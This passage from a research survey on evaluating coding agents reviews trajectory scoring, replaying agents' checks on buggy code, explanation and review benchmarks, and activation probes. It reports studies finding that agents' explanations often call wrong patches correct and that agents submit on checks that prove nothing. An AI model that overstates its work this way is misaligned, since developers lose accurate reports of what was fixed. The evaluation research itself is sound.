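A missed test doesn't always mean missing knowledge, either. Mehta and colleagues think that the model understood the FastAPI feature but lost one requirement between reading the list and finishing the code, which would be a slip. Their training results fit this view. After training on 1,700 other tasks with the partial score as the reward, the model passed 43.4% of DeepSWE, up from 26.5% in their own earlier run. They read pairs of trajectories and concluded that the model had learned to finish and check its work, rather than learning new facts about the subject matter. If so, s rose while the share of tasks it understood changed little. However, they mostly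 read tasks that the trained model had newly solved, and their company, Surge AI, supplied the training tasks.

Which tests failed is more informative than the percentage that failed. Sixteen failures that all involve the same two methods point to one lost requirement, while the same number spread over the whole feature would suggest a more general misunderstanding. DeepSWE makes this pattern visible because a task can have over a hundred target tests. The median SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, so its partial score can only be 0 or 1.

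## What the steps of a passing run show

An agent can pass a task without correctly diagnosing the problem, while some failed runs do contain the correct diagnosis. Researchers have therefore searched trajectories for passes in which the agent tried edits until the error disappeared, or submitted its first idea without running anything. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) treats the agent's behaviour as a second dimension of evaluation, alongside task success. A trajectory records how the agent worked, and evaluators have to infer from it what the agent knew.

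### Comparing a passing run with other passing runs

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, grade each passing run by comparing it with other runs that passed the same task. They collected 2,614 trajectories by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold on 60 Verified tasks. Their method needs at least five passing runs per task, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 trajectories, 1,136 of them passing. It has four steps:

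1. A program labels every action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before, so reading a test file counts as exploration before the first edit but can count as verification afterwards.
2. The program merges five passing runs of a task into a branching graph. Equivalent actions become a single point, even if one agent searched with `grep` and another with `rg`. Where the agents did different things, the graph branches, so each path is a way of working that led to a pass.
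3. It compares a run with this graph, which never includes the run itself.
4. It gives the run a score from 0 to 100.

The score is a weighted sum of six terms, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.25·coverage + 0.25·coherence + 0.18·stages + 0.12·stage order + 0.10·alignment + 0.10·outcome

Coverage is the share of the closest path's actions that also occur in the run, and alignment takes their order into account. The two stage terms make similar comparisons using only the four labels. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Coherence depends only on the run itself:

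coherence = 100 × forward/(forward + backward) × (1 − retries/all moves)

A forward move goes from exploring to editing or from editing to testing, a backward move goes the other way, and a retry repeats nearly the same action. A run of 12 moves, with six forward, two backward and four retries, scores 100 × 6/8 × 8/12, or 50.

Sahoo and colleagues call a pass "ideal" if it scores at least 70, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. Of the passing runs, 20.2% were ideal, 69.1% solid and 10.7% lucky. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes to 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models but the third-highest average score on the runs it passed.

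### What a "lucky pass" is

A second set of rules sorted the 122 lucky passes into five kinds.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | Average length in steps | Runs with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified: a quick edit, then submission | 19 | 3 | 19 |
| Brute force: repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 36 | 17 |
| Incomplete: a partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 12 | 18 |
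| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Different from the reference but valid | 15 | 16 | 2 |

Almost two-thirds of the score's weight goes to terms that measure resemblance to other passing runs, so a run can be labelled "lucky" even if the agent knew what it was doing. On one Sphinx task, GPT-5.2-Codex read the relevant code, reproduced the bug, fixed it and checked the fix. It scored 37 because the reference runs had approached the task differently. Without the 15 runs of this kind, the lucky share falls to 9.4%.

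The coherence term also penalises an agent for returning to the code after a test, although a failed test is often a good reason to read further. Agents looped back over earlier work more often in ideal runs (47.6%) than in lucky ones (18.0%), apparently because the ideal runs were longer and more thorough. Lucky runs stood out for the steps they wasted on blind retries, which averaged 11.4 when such retries occurred, against 2.7 in ideal runs.

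Some of the untidiness comes after the agent has solved the problem. On a Django task that needed a one-line fix, GPT-4.1 found the right file at step 2 and made a working edit at step 6. It ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, then spent another 57 steps rereading the same directories. The run used 2.6 million tokens and counts as lucky. It shows that the model was bad at stopping, but gives little reason to think the model misunderstood the fault.

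The minimal passes, by contrast, are too short to show whether the agent understood the fault at once, remembered the answer or guessed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19. Runs of about three steps give an agent little chance to learn anything, so the fix must have come mostly from the issue, a quick look at the code and prior knowledge.

Sahoo and colleagues blame the incomplete fixes on gaps in the tests, but their evidence is that these runs had little in common with the reference runs, not that the patches failed stronger tests. Their 10.7% figure describes how agents worked, while Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong describes how the patches behaved, so the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence.

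The task requests-1724 produced 16 of the 122 lucky passes, more than any other task. Sahoo and colleagues report that in one of these runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code. In another, GPT-4.1 took 34 steps, also without an edit. An unchanged program should fail the fail-to-pass tests, so either these trajectories are missing an edit or the tests do not reliably fail on the faulty code, in which case the passes really were luck.

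The 10.7% also depends on the choice of cutoff and of reference runs. The cutoff of 47 best separated passes from failures in a pilot study, but for a differently weighted score, and nobody checked it against a judgment of what the agents understood. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references using only other models' passing runs, the lucky share was 8.3%. The 10.7% is best read as the share of passes that looked disorderly or unusual.

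### Habits that go with passing and failing

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for particular habits instead of calculating one score. Their program, TraceProbe, applies fixed rules to each trajectory. For example, it records a "search loop" when an agent makes at least ten searches or file reads in a row without editing a file or running a test. The researchers ran all 500 Verified tasks once in each of five settings: Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold.

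Search loops occurred in 41.1% of resolved runs and 56.1% of failed ones. About 66% of runs with a search loop passed, compared with 78% of those without. Task difficulty may explain much of this modest difference, since loops occurred in 34% of runs on the easiest tasks and 68% on the hardest. An agent that reads ten files in a row may be lost or may be tracing a fault through them.

Surprisingly, resolved runs were slightly more likely than failed ones to end without a recognised test command (63.2% against 58.2%). However, TraceProbe's rules probably miss many of the checks that agents make. They detected a passing test or similar command in fewer than 5% of runs in every setting, which is implausibly low for modern coding agents.

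Two passing runs on the same pytest issue show how hard it is to judge an agent's understanding from its steps. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code took ten steps, and none of its actions failed. GLM-5 in OpenCode took 49 steps, repeatedly failing and recovering. The shorter run was more efficient, but GLM-5 may have started with less knowledge, learned more along the way, and understood the fault just as well by the end.

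Shu and colleagues call their comparisons between resolved and failed runs descriptive, not causal, and say that TraceProbe cannot establish why a particular run failed. They also compared failed runs with successful ones on the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. The failed run typically first turned to a different function about 20 steps before it ended. Like Kim and colleagues' TRAJEVAL, this comparison shows where to start looking for a cause. On SWE-Bench Pro, search loops were again more common in failed runs, but five of the other seven patterns they compared were now more common in the opposite group.

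### A fix with less mathematics

Reading a single run closely can show more than the overall sequence of steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* examines a SymPy task, sympy-12236, that only one of three agents solved. SymPy gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials because it simplified an expression incorrectly. The successful agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, reproduced the error and suspected that the code was using integer division where it should have allowed fractions.

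The agent's patch lets SymPy do the simplified integer calculation and then compares the result with the original value. If the two are not mathematically identical, SymPy keeps the original number type. The developers instead corrected the function that converts fractions to polynomials. The researchers judged that the agent's patch shows less mathematical knowledge but still fixes the problem through defensive programming, guarding against a bad value instead of preventing it.

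This agent had much of the task knowledge. It knew where a wrong value appeared and what condition a right one had to meet, and it had a test that reproduced the bug. It may have lacked a full account of why the conversion went wrong. That would matter if other code that calls the faulty function still gets a wrong result, and the pass does not show whether any does. The case was one of only three that the researchers described in detail, so it shows that such passes occur but not how often.

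In another of the three cases, all three agents seem to have diagnosed the bug correctly, but only OpenHands passed. When pylint searched folders recursively, it ignored the user's list of files to skip. OpenHands worked out that pylint applied the list only after collecting the files, and moved the check earlier. SWE-agent also reasoned correctly, but its first edit made pylint skip every file, and the agent never recovered. Prometheus reached the same diagnosis as OpenHands by reading the code but hit a limit before it could write a patch. Here the written reasoning is better evidence of what each agent knew than the test result is.

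On the SymPy task, OpenHands wrongly blamed the symbols in the expression and added code to handle one new error after another. Its own tests then gave the output it expected, but the patch failed the hidden test. When an agent's own test passes, that is therefore evidence against only the errors the test would have caught.

### Checks that would also have passed on the buggy code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often agents' passing checks were relevant to the bug. They give the example of a date-formatting function that handles local conventions wrongly. An agent edits the function, then tests that it returns a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the edit too, so it is no evidence that the bug is gone.

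The BSG-VA method records every check an agent runs after its first edit to the program. It separates the test code from the agent's other changes, then replays the check on the buggy code (B), the agent's code at that moment (S) and the code with the gold patch (G). The combination of the three results determines the check's role.

Xu and Wu applied this to 643 rollouts by GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks. Half the tasks came from Verified and half from GitHub issues filed after the model's training ended.

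| Role of the check | Buggy code | Agent's code | Gold patch | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the bug and accepts the developers' fix | Fail | Pass | Pass | 1,007 |
| Detects a difference but rejects the developers' fix | Fail | Pass | Fail | 370 |
| Shows only that nothing it tests has broken | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1,141 |
| Misleading | Pass | Pass | Fail | 30 |
| Did not pass when the agent ran it | – | – | – | 797 |
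| Not comparable, for instance because of an import error | – | – | – | 370 |
| Unstable: the result changed when replayed | – | – | – | 15 |

The first four rows contain 2,548 passing checks. Of these, 1,171 (46.0%) also passed on the buggy code, so the agent could not use them to tell whether it had fixed the reported bug. It could still use most of them to check that the patch had not broken something else.

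The second row shows a different weakness. More than a quarter of the checks that failed on the buggy code would also have failed on the gold patch. Agents, like the developers who wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests, sometimes test a detail of their own solution that the issue doesn't require.

A rollout can contain both useful and useless checks, so Xu and Wu also counted the rollouts that relied only on useless ones. In 23.8% of the rollouts where they gave the agent no extra feedback, it submitted a patch after one or more passing checks, all of which would also have passed on the buggy code. In 72.9%, it had run at least one check that failed on the buggy code.

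This bears directly on the fourth part of task knowledge, what would show that a fix works. But an agent with no discriminating check may still have had that knowledge. BSG-VA leaves out anything the agent ran before its first edit, including attempts to reproduce the bug. It also classifies a check by whether it passes, so it may not count a check in which the agent prints a value and correctly sees that it has changed. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines six models on Verified and, as Xu and Wu summarise it, finds that most of their checks print values for inspection instead of testing them automatically.

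The 23.8% also isn't specific to passing runs. About 34% of the same rollouts failed the official tests, so every rollout without useful evidence could have been a failure. That is unlikely, but the published rates don't show how many successful patches relied on uninformative checks.

### Better evidence with the same resolve rate

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents would check their work better if they knew which checks were uninformative. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions:

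- **Baseline:** the agent worked as usual.
- **Reminder:** after a passing check, a message told the agent that the check might cover only part of the issue and asked it to consider whether it was sensitive to the reported behaviour.
- **Feedback:** after a passing check, the system replayed it on the buggy code and told the agent the result, with similar advice.

The reminder makes it possible to separate the effect of the new information from that of being prompted to think about testing.

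| Share of rollouts | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted on uninformative checks alone | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had a check that fails on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, feedback reduced submissions on uninformative evidence by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). The effect is clear but smaller than the 10 points that Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The resolve rate rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

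Yet the quality of an agent's evidence does predict whether it resolves a task. Xu and Wu fitted one statistical model to general information about the tasks and another that also included the evidence, then tested both on repositories not used in the fitting. The first model ranked a random success above a random failure 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and adding the evidence raised this to 69%.

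A common cause would explain both results. An agent that knows `kernS` crashes because one path never sets a variable can both repair that path and write a test that crashes on the old code. The good test would then be a sign of knowledge the agent already had. Telling another agent that its test is uninformative may lead it to write a better one, but does not tell it why the fault occurs. Task difficulty could also explain both results, since bugs that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to fix.

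But the experiment does not rule out that better evidence helps agents succeed. With feedback, only about seven more rollouts in every hundred included a check that fails on the buggy code. Even if such a check raised a rollout's chance of success by 50 percentage points, the overall resolve rate would rise by less than four points. The 95% interval for the change in resolve rate runs from −3.7 to +4.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of that size. The experiment is better evidence about what the resolve rate measures, because agents became noticeably better at testing their fixes while the resolve rate hardly changed.

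The effect of feedback also seems to depend on the model. On a subset of 20 tasks, the related model GPT-5.6 Terra submitted on uninformative evidence in 40.5% of baseline rollouts, compared with 18.9% for Sol. The reminder alone reduced Terra's rate by 7.5 points, and adding the replay results had no detectable further effect. These estimates are rough because there were so few tasks.

### A good check that a wrong patch also passes

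The best kind of check in BSG-VA fails on the buggy code and passes with the gold patch, but passing even this kind does not guarantee a correct fix. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django. Programs often hold output back before sending it, and "flushing" sends it immediately. The issue was that calling `flush()` on Django's wrapper around output streams did nothing.

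The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text and then checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. Devstral Small 2 repaired the `flush()` method. Qwen3-Coder-30B left it broken and made the wrapper flush after every write instead. Both patches pass, Qwen's because the flushes during the writes are enough for the test.

When the check is replayed in BSG-VA's way, it gives the same three results for both patches: it fails on the buggy code, passes on the agent's code, and passes with the gold patch. Gao told the patches apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before calling `flush()`, which made Qwen's patch fail. Qwen's patch also crashed on output objects that can write but not flush, which had worked before. The comparison shows that a check can detect the bug without testing what the user asked for. Gao notes that this does not refute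 BSG-VA, which records more than the three results.

Gao also describes five cases in which agents tested a stand-in for the real program. Their scripts passed on the original code, the agent's code and the gold patch, but all five patches failed direct tests of the real program. Two of the agents submitted voluntarily after their simulation succeeded. In these cases the trajectory contains a deliberate verification step, and a program that only labels steps could easily give the agent credit for it.

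A correct repair can also follow from a false explanation. For a bug in a C++ library for JSON data, Gao gave repair agents diagnostic notes that a model had written. All four runs with notes produced a working repair, compared with one of two without. But according to the notes, the bug was in a returned iterator (an object that marks a position in a list). In a replay of the original code, the iterator was correct in all 32 cases tested, while the array was correct in only 20.

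On two other tasks, agents succeeded in four of four runs when they received only the section of the notes suggesting a repair, but in one of four when they received the full notes, including the explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations do harm, because Gao picked tasks where the notes had already helped, and dropping the other sections also changed how the advice was emphasized and presented. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a plausible diagnosis in a successful run as proof that the agent understood the fault. The cases come from small models and tasks chosen for their mechanisms, so we can't use them to estimate how common these effects are.

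### Tidy runs and remembered answers

An orderly run may also start from a memorised fix. The agent opens the right file, makes the edit, writes a test and runs it, much as an expert would, and AgentLens would probably score the run well. All AgentLens tasks come from Verified, where Chen, Yang and colleagues found signs that every model they tested had memorised patches or tests. Good checks by the agent don't rule out memorisation either, because a model that has memorised the fix may also have memorised the developers' test. Xu and Wu reduced this risk by taking half of their tasks from after the model's training.

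If an edit depends on a detail that appears neither in the issue nor in anything the agent opened before making the edit, the detail must have come from prior knowledge or a guess. Opening the relevant code first doesn't show that the agent derived the fix from it, because an agent can read all of that code and then write a fix it already remembered.

The scaffold affects these records too. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compares 126 agent configurations and finds that signals such as the error rate or the share of steps spent on tests are associated with success in some and failure in others. For measures of a trajectory's overall shape, the scaffold explained more of this disagreement than the other factor in the analysis. For the mix of actions and the raw error rate, neither factor explained it better than chance.

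In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, for example, OpenHands averaged 54 steps when it passed a Verified task and 99 when it failed, while SWE-agent averaged 152 when it passed. A 100-step run is therefore about average for an OpenHands failure but much shorter than the average SWE-agent success. The two agents used different models, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

Shu and colleagues compared runs of the same model in different scaffolds. GPT-5.4's choice of files differed noticeably between OpenCode and Codex in 93.0% of comparisons. For Opus 4.6 in OpenCode and Claude Code, the figure was only 18.6%, so the effect of a scaffold also depends on the model.

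A scaffold can produce some of the behaviour that looks like knowledge. Xu and Wu repeated their baseline on 20 tasks in a scaffold that makes the agent plan first and verify its work before submitting. The share of rollouts that ended with only uninformative checks fell from 18.9% to 8.3%. Both scaffolds used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's prior knowledge of how to test a fix was the same, but the new scaffold required it to use that knowledge.

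## Asking the agent, and reading its internal states

A trajectory records an agent's actions but only part of its knowledge. Wang and colleagues traced wrong patches to false statements in agents' reasoning, and found that only 18.5% of that reasoning consisted of checkable statements about the task. Researchers can get fuller evidence of what an agent knew by questioning it or by looking for the knowledge in the numbers that the model computes internally.

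### Explanations that let another model answer

Agents can usually explain the fault and their fix, but explanations are hard to grade because a fluent one can still be wrong. *ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) grades them indirectly, by giving the agent's explanation to a second language model that has to answer questions using the explanation alone. An explanation scores higher when the second model answers more questions correctly.

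The questions cover how the buggy code was meant to behave and how the agent's patch changes its behaviour. For the SymPy bug, the second model might have to say what `kernS` should return for `(2*x)/(x-1)` and what the patched version returns for a similar string. These questions test knowledge of the required behaviour and of whether the fix works, but they do not directly test whether the agent knows why the fault occurs.

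ExplainBench ranks agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, so the agents that pass the most tasks do not always explain their work best. This is some evidence that a resolve rate does not measure everything an agent knows. But an agent that writes short summaries could lose marks for facts it knew and left out.

Pan and colleagues also found that explanations often call a patch correct when it is wrong. This is partly expected, because an agent normally submits a patch when it believes the patch works. It would be more informative to test whether agents express more doubt about their wrong patches than about their correct ones. The researchers then built a second agent that runs extra tests and revises the explanation, which improved the explanations of every agent they evaluated. The revised explanation is more useful to a developer but is worse evidence of what the first agent knew,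 because some of its information comes from the later tests.

A test of this kind also needs a score for the second model without any explanation, because that model may already know the project. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) cites ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model made predictions with the help of explanations. None of the explanation methods worked better than giving the model no explanation.

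Another way to check a model's explanation of code is to have the model write the code again from that explanation. HumanEvalExplain, which *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) describes, does this with correct functions and grades the results with tests. But because the same model does both jobs, an explanation that only names a famous algorithm might be enough to pass.

*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) removes the second model and expresses the explanation as three conditions that a computer can check. One describes the inputs that trigger the fault, and another describes the output. The third, the "infection condition", describes where the program's internal state goes wrong. For `kernS`, these would be the strings that take the faulty path, the expression the function should return, and the fact that `kern` has no value at the line that reads it. The first two conditions form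 a test, which counts as correct if it fails on the buggy program and passes on the fixed one. The three conditions cover most of what task knowledge means, though an agent might understand a fault and still be bad at writing them.

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses a kind of oral exam. The model sees a buggy function, the fix it proposed, and an altered version of that function, and has to explain how to fix the altered version. A model that had only memorised the original fix might struggle. But since the prompt contains both the original function and the fix, a fresh copy of the model that didn't write the patch could take the same exam. A good answer shows what the model can work out from the patch, which may be more than it had worked out when it wrote the patch.

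### Questions about how a project works

In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask about whole projects instead of single faults. Their 500 questions come from GitHub Discussions, where users ask a project's developers for help, and cover 50 projects and 15 programming languages. Unlike many bug reports, these questions seldom include error messages or file names that lead straight to the fault. The projects all date from 2024 or later, so models are less likely to have learned them in training. Human reviewers discarded more than half of the 1,107 candidate questions, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the repository.

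Each of 20 models explored the code in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and wrote an answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then marked each answer out of ten using a checklist based on the answer that the project's developers had accepted. Nine points were for particular technical facts and one was for clarity. The checklist made the marking more consistent. Over five rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's average score varied by 3.2 percentage points with the checklist and 8.3 with general ratings.

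GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 62.7%, and got full marks on 26.0% of the questions. It earned 84.7% of the points for clarity but only 60.3% of the points for technical facts, and every other model showed a similar gap. An answer's clarity is therefore weak evidence that it is correct. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and current ones may do better, although GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-5.2.

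Yang and colleagues describe a failure they call "edit bias", in which a model proposes changes to the code when it should be working out how the code behaves. They had a language model classify the answers that scored below 60%. Edit bias accounted for 10.4% of GPT-5.2's poor answers, 13.0% of a Claude model's and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. All three models more often found the right code and misread it (29.2%, 43.0% and 26.0%). Like the failed runs on Verified, these results suggest that finding code is often easier than understanding it.

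Their main example doesn't quite fit the name. A user of adk-python asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs, because Windows would not let it create a symbolic link (a small file that points to another file). GPT-5.2 planned the new setting in detail, but the program would still have tried to create the link and crashed. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead. That is also a change to the code, so GPT-5.2's mistake was missing the cause, not proposing an edit. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2's code might have passed a test that checked only whether the new setting existed.

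*RACE-Bench* (2026) scores what agents write while working on requests for new features against reference reasoning. Its three agents scored between 9.2 and 9.6, presumably out of ten, for understanding the goal of a request, but did less well at planning the steps. They almost never explained the relevant concepts before exploring or editing. *RACE-Bench* infers from the high goal scores that the agents understood those concepts, which is plausible, but asking them directly would have tested it.

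### Telling correct code from wrong code

An agent that understands a fix should be able to judge whether it works. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested this as part of BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, builds on its code from earlier requests, and is not told whether the hidden tests passed. On average, the ten models completed 51% of the chains.

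For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in a different attempt. All ten models then judged the 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. They were right 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

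The Claude and GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Only 4% to 19% of the pairs had a wrong version that failed the reviewer's tests and a correct version that passed them.

The pairing makes this strong evidence. Both versions answer the same request and come from the same model, so a reviewer can't do well just by recognising a hard task or a weak model. Still, the result may understate what models can do. The models that wrote the wrong implementations had already submitted them as finished, so the easiest mistakes to spot were probably gone. Language models also wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no human has reviewed the requests yet, so in some pairs the "wrong" version may break a rule that the request never states.

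*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports much better results on programs with planted defects. Current models flagged nearly every buggy program, and other models that checked the reviews judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly flagged programs identified the defect. Planted defects are probably easier to recognise than mistakes that a capable model has made and overlooked, so a model's ability to judge code seems to depend heavily on the kind of mistake.

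Cuadron and Gupta also told agents that their work had failed verification, without saying what was wrong. The share of newly failing tests that the agents repaired rose from 8–30% to 28–60% across the ten models, and from 30.1% to 60.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents must therefore have been able to find some of their mistakes but had no reason to look for them.

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Yet as reviewers, both models had rejected around half of the correct implementations. Their verdicts on finished code may therefore be a poor guide to what they know when they can edit it.

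### Fixing code that is already correct

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgment by what they did rather than by the verdicts they gave. They applied the gold patch to 200 Verified tasks, then gave agents the original issue as if the bug still existed. The right response was to leave the program alone, although agents could add tests or change comments and documentation. The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

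The results depended strongly on the instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly left the program unchanged.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue first, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

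An agent may therefore make an unnecessary edit because it thinks the task calls for one, even if it knows that the bug is gone. To count these cases, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read Sonnet's trajectories and record whether Sonnet had acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. With only the issue text, Sonnet acknowledged this in 136 of the 200 runs and edited the program anyway in about 18 of them. These were only a quarter of its unnecessary edits, so in most of the others it had apparently not noticed the fix. When told to reproduce the issue and then fix it, Sonnet edited the program in at least 28 runs after acknowledging that nothing was wrong. These counts are approximate because about a fifth of GPT-5.4's labels disagreed with a human's.

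A second experiment suggests that telling agents they could change nothing does not solve the problem, but mainly makes them readier to stop. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks and applied a failed patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to each, so that the bug still needed work. Given only the issue text, Sonnet left this faulty code unchanged in 70.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both rates are higher than those for correctly fixed code. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, but there is little sign that either model could tell a good fix from a bad one. With the instruction that had worked best in the first experiment, the rates of wrongly doing nothing rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

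Some of the correct decisions to stop also required little understanding of the code. Sonnet had looked at the project's history, where the latest entry was the fix itself, in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly changed nothing and 31.4% of the runs where it made an unnecessary edit. When the researchers removed the history and the ready-made test environment, Sonnet's rate of leaving correct code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%.

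Gloaguen and colleagues write that their design avoids contamination, since an agent gains nothing by reproducing a memorised patch. But remembering the published fix could still help an agent recognise that the fix is already there.

### The same questions before and after a run

A good answer at the end of a run shows that the agent can answer, but not when it learned what it needed. The model may have known the answer before it opened a file, or it may be able to infer it from the patch it has just written. A test of acquired knowledge therefore needs three scores on the same questions:

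1. **Before the run:** a fresh copy of the model answers from the issue text alone, without the repository.
2. **After the run:** the agent answers with its whole trajectory still available but without its tools, since otherwise it could go on learning during the test.
3. **From the patch only:** another fresh copy of the model sees the issue text and the submitted patch, and nothing else from the run.

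Let B, A and P be the shares of correct answers before the run, after it and from the patch alone. Then

A − B estimates what the agent acquired during the run

A − P estimates how much of its knowledge a reader could not reconstruct from the patch

B includes prior knowledge, anything the issue gives away and lucky guesses. Subtracting B removes all three, provided the agent guesses about equally well both times. Asking the first set of questions doesn't show the agent what to look for during the task, because the copy that answers those questions never attempts it.

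The patch-only score matters because a reader can infer a lot from a patch. For example, if a patch gives `kern` a value at the top of `kernS`, any competent reader can infer that some code path used to leave `kern` unassigned. The reader should be the same model as the agent, because a stronger model could infer more from the same patch.

The scores in this table are invented to show how the three would work together.

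| Before | Patch only | After | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 85% | The model knew most of the answers before the run. |
| 30% | 80% | 85% | The score rose a lot, but the patch alone explains nearly all of the rise. |
| 30% | 45% | 85% | The agent learned much that its patch does not reveal. |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | The agent learned little that the questions cover, even if its patch passed. |

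In the second row, the agent may well have learned the cause by tracing the fault through the code, but its answers can't show this, because someone who had only read the patch would have done almost as well. It would be better to ask about things the patch leaves out, such as what the original code returns for an unfamiliar input or which other functions receive the wrong value. The examiner can check these answers by running the code, without relying on the gold patch.

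The difference A − B is also hard to interpret when B is high. A model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, however carefully it studies the code. Private or newly written code leaves more room for improvement. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generate whole programs, so a model cannot have seen them. They score edits rather than answers, but their programs would suit the design well. In their hardest task, the agent must move the logic that two classes share into a common parent class and preserve every difference between them. Agents' accuracy fell as the classes grew, although the edits stayed small.

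It is unclear whether any published study has combined all three measurements, though several cover one of them. Liang and colleagues in effect measured B for a single question when they had models name the faulty file from the issue alone. Pan and colleagues questioned a second model about the agent's explanation after the run, and the viva comes close to a patch-only test. These figures can't simply be combined, because they come from different questions, models and tasks.

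### Reading correctness from a model's activations

Questions can only reveal knowledge that the agent puts into words. Researchers can also look for knowledge in the model's internal activations, using a simple classifier called a probe. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The probe learns to predict some property from those numbers.

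Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They ran both up to ten times on every task in Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 22,714 runs. They tested the program after every edit and recorded hidden states, each with 2,048 numbers, at every fifth token that the agent wrote. The probe has the form

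P(property holds) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that turns ability minus difficulty into a probability in item response theory. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, and the language model itself stays unchanged.

The researchers trained separate probes for four properties of the program at that moment: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all of the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it now fails a test that used to pass.

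They report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure Ge and colleagues used for their predictions. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so random scores give about 0.5. Suppose the probe gives three correct programs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect programs 0.7 and 0.3. The correct program scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect program, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. An AUC of 0.83 therefore does not mean that the probe is right about 83% of individual programs.

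The table gives the AUC at the best layer for each probe.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Has broken a passing test | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The figures for parsing on Verified are low, possibly because over 92% of the program versions there parse, which leaves few failures to train the probe on. Most of the signal was in the middle layers.

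Silva and colleagues included several sensible controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level, so the method does not find patterns in noise. All runs of a given task went into either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not do well on the test data by memorising how a task usually turns out. Probes for passing all tests or failing fewer of them also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on, usually with a modest drop in performance.

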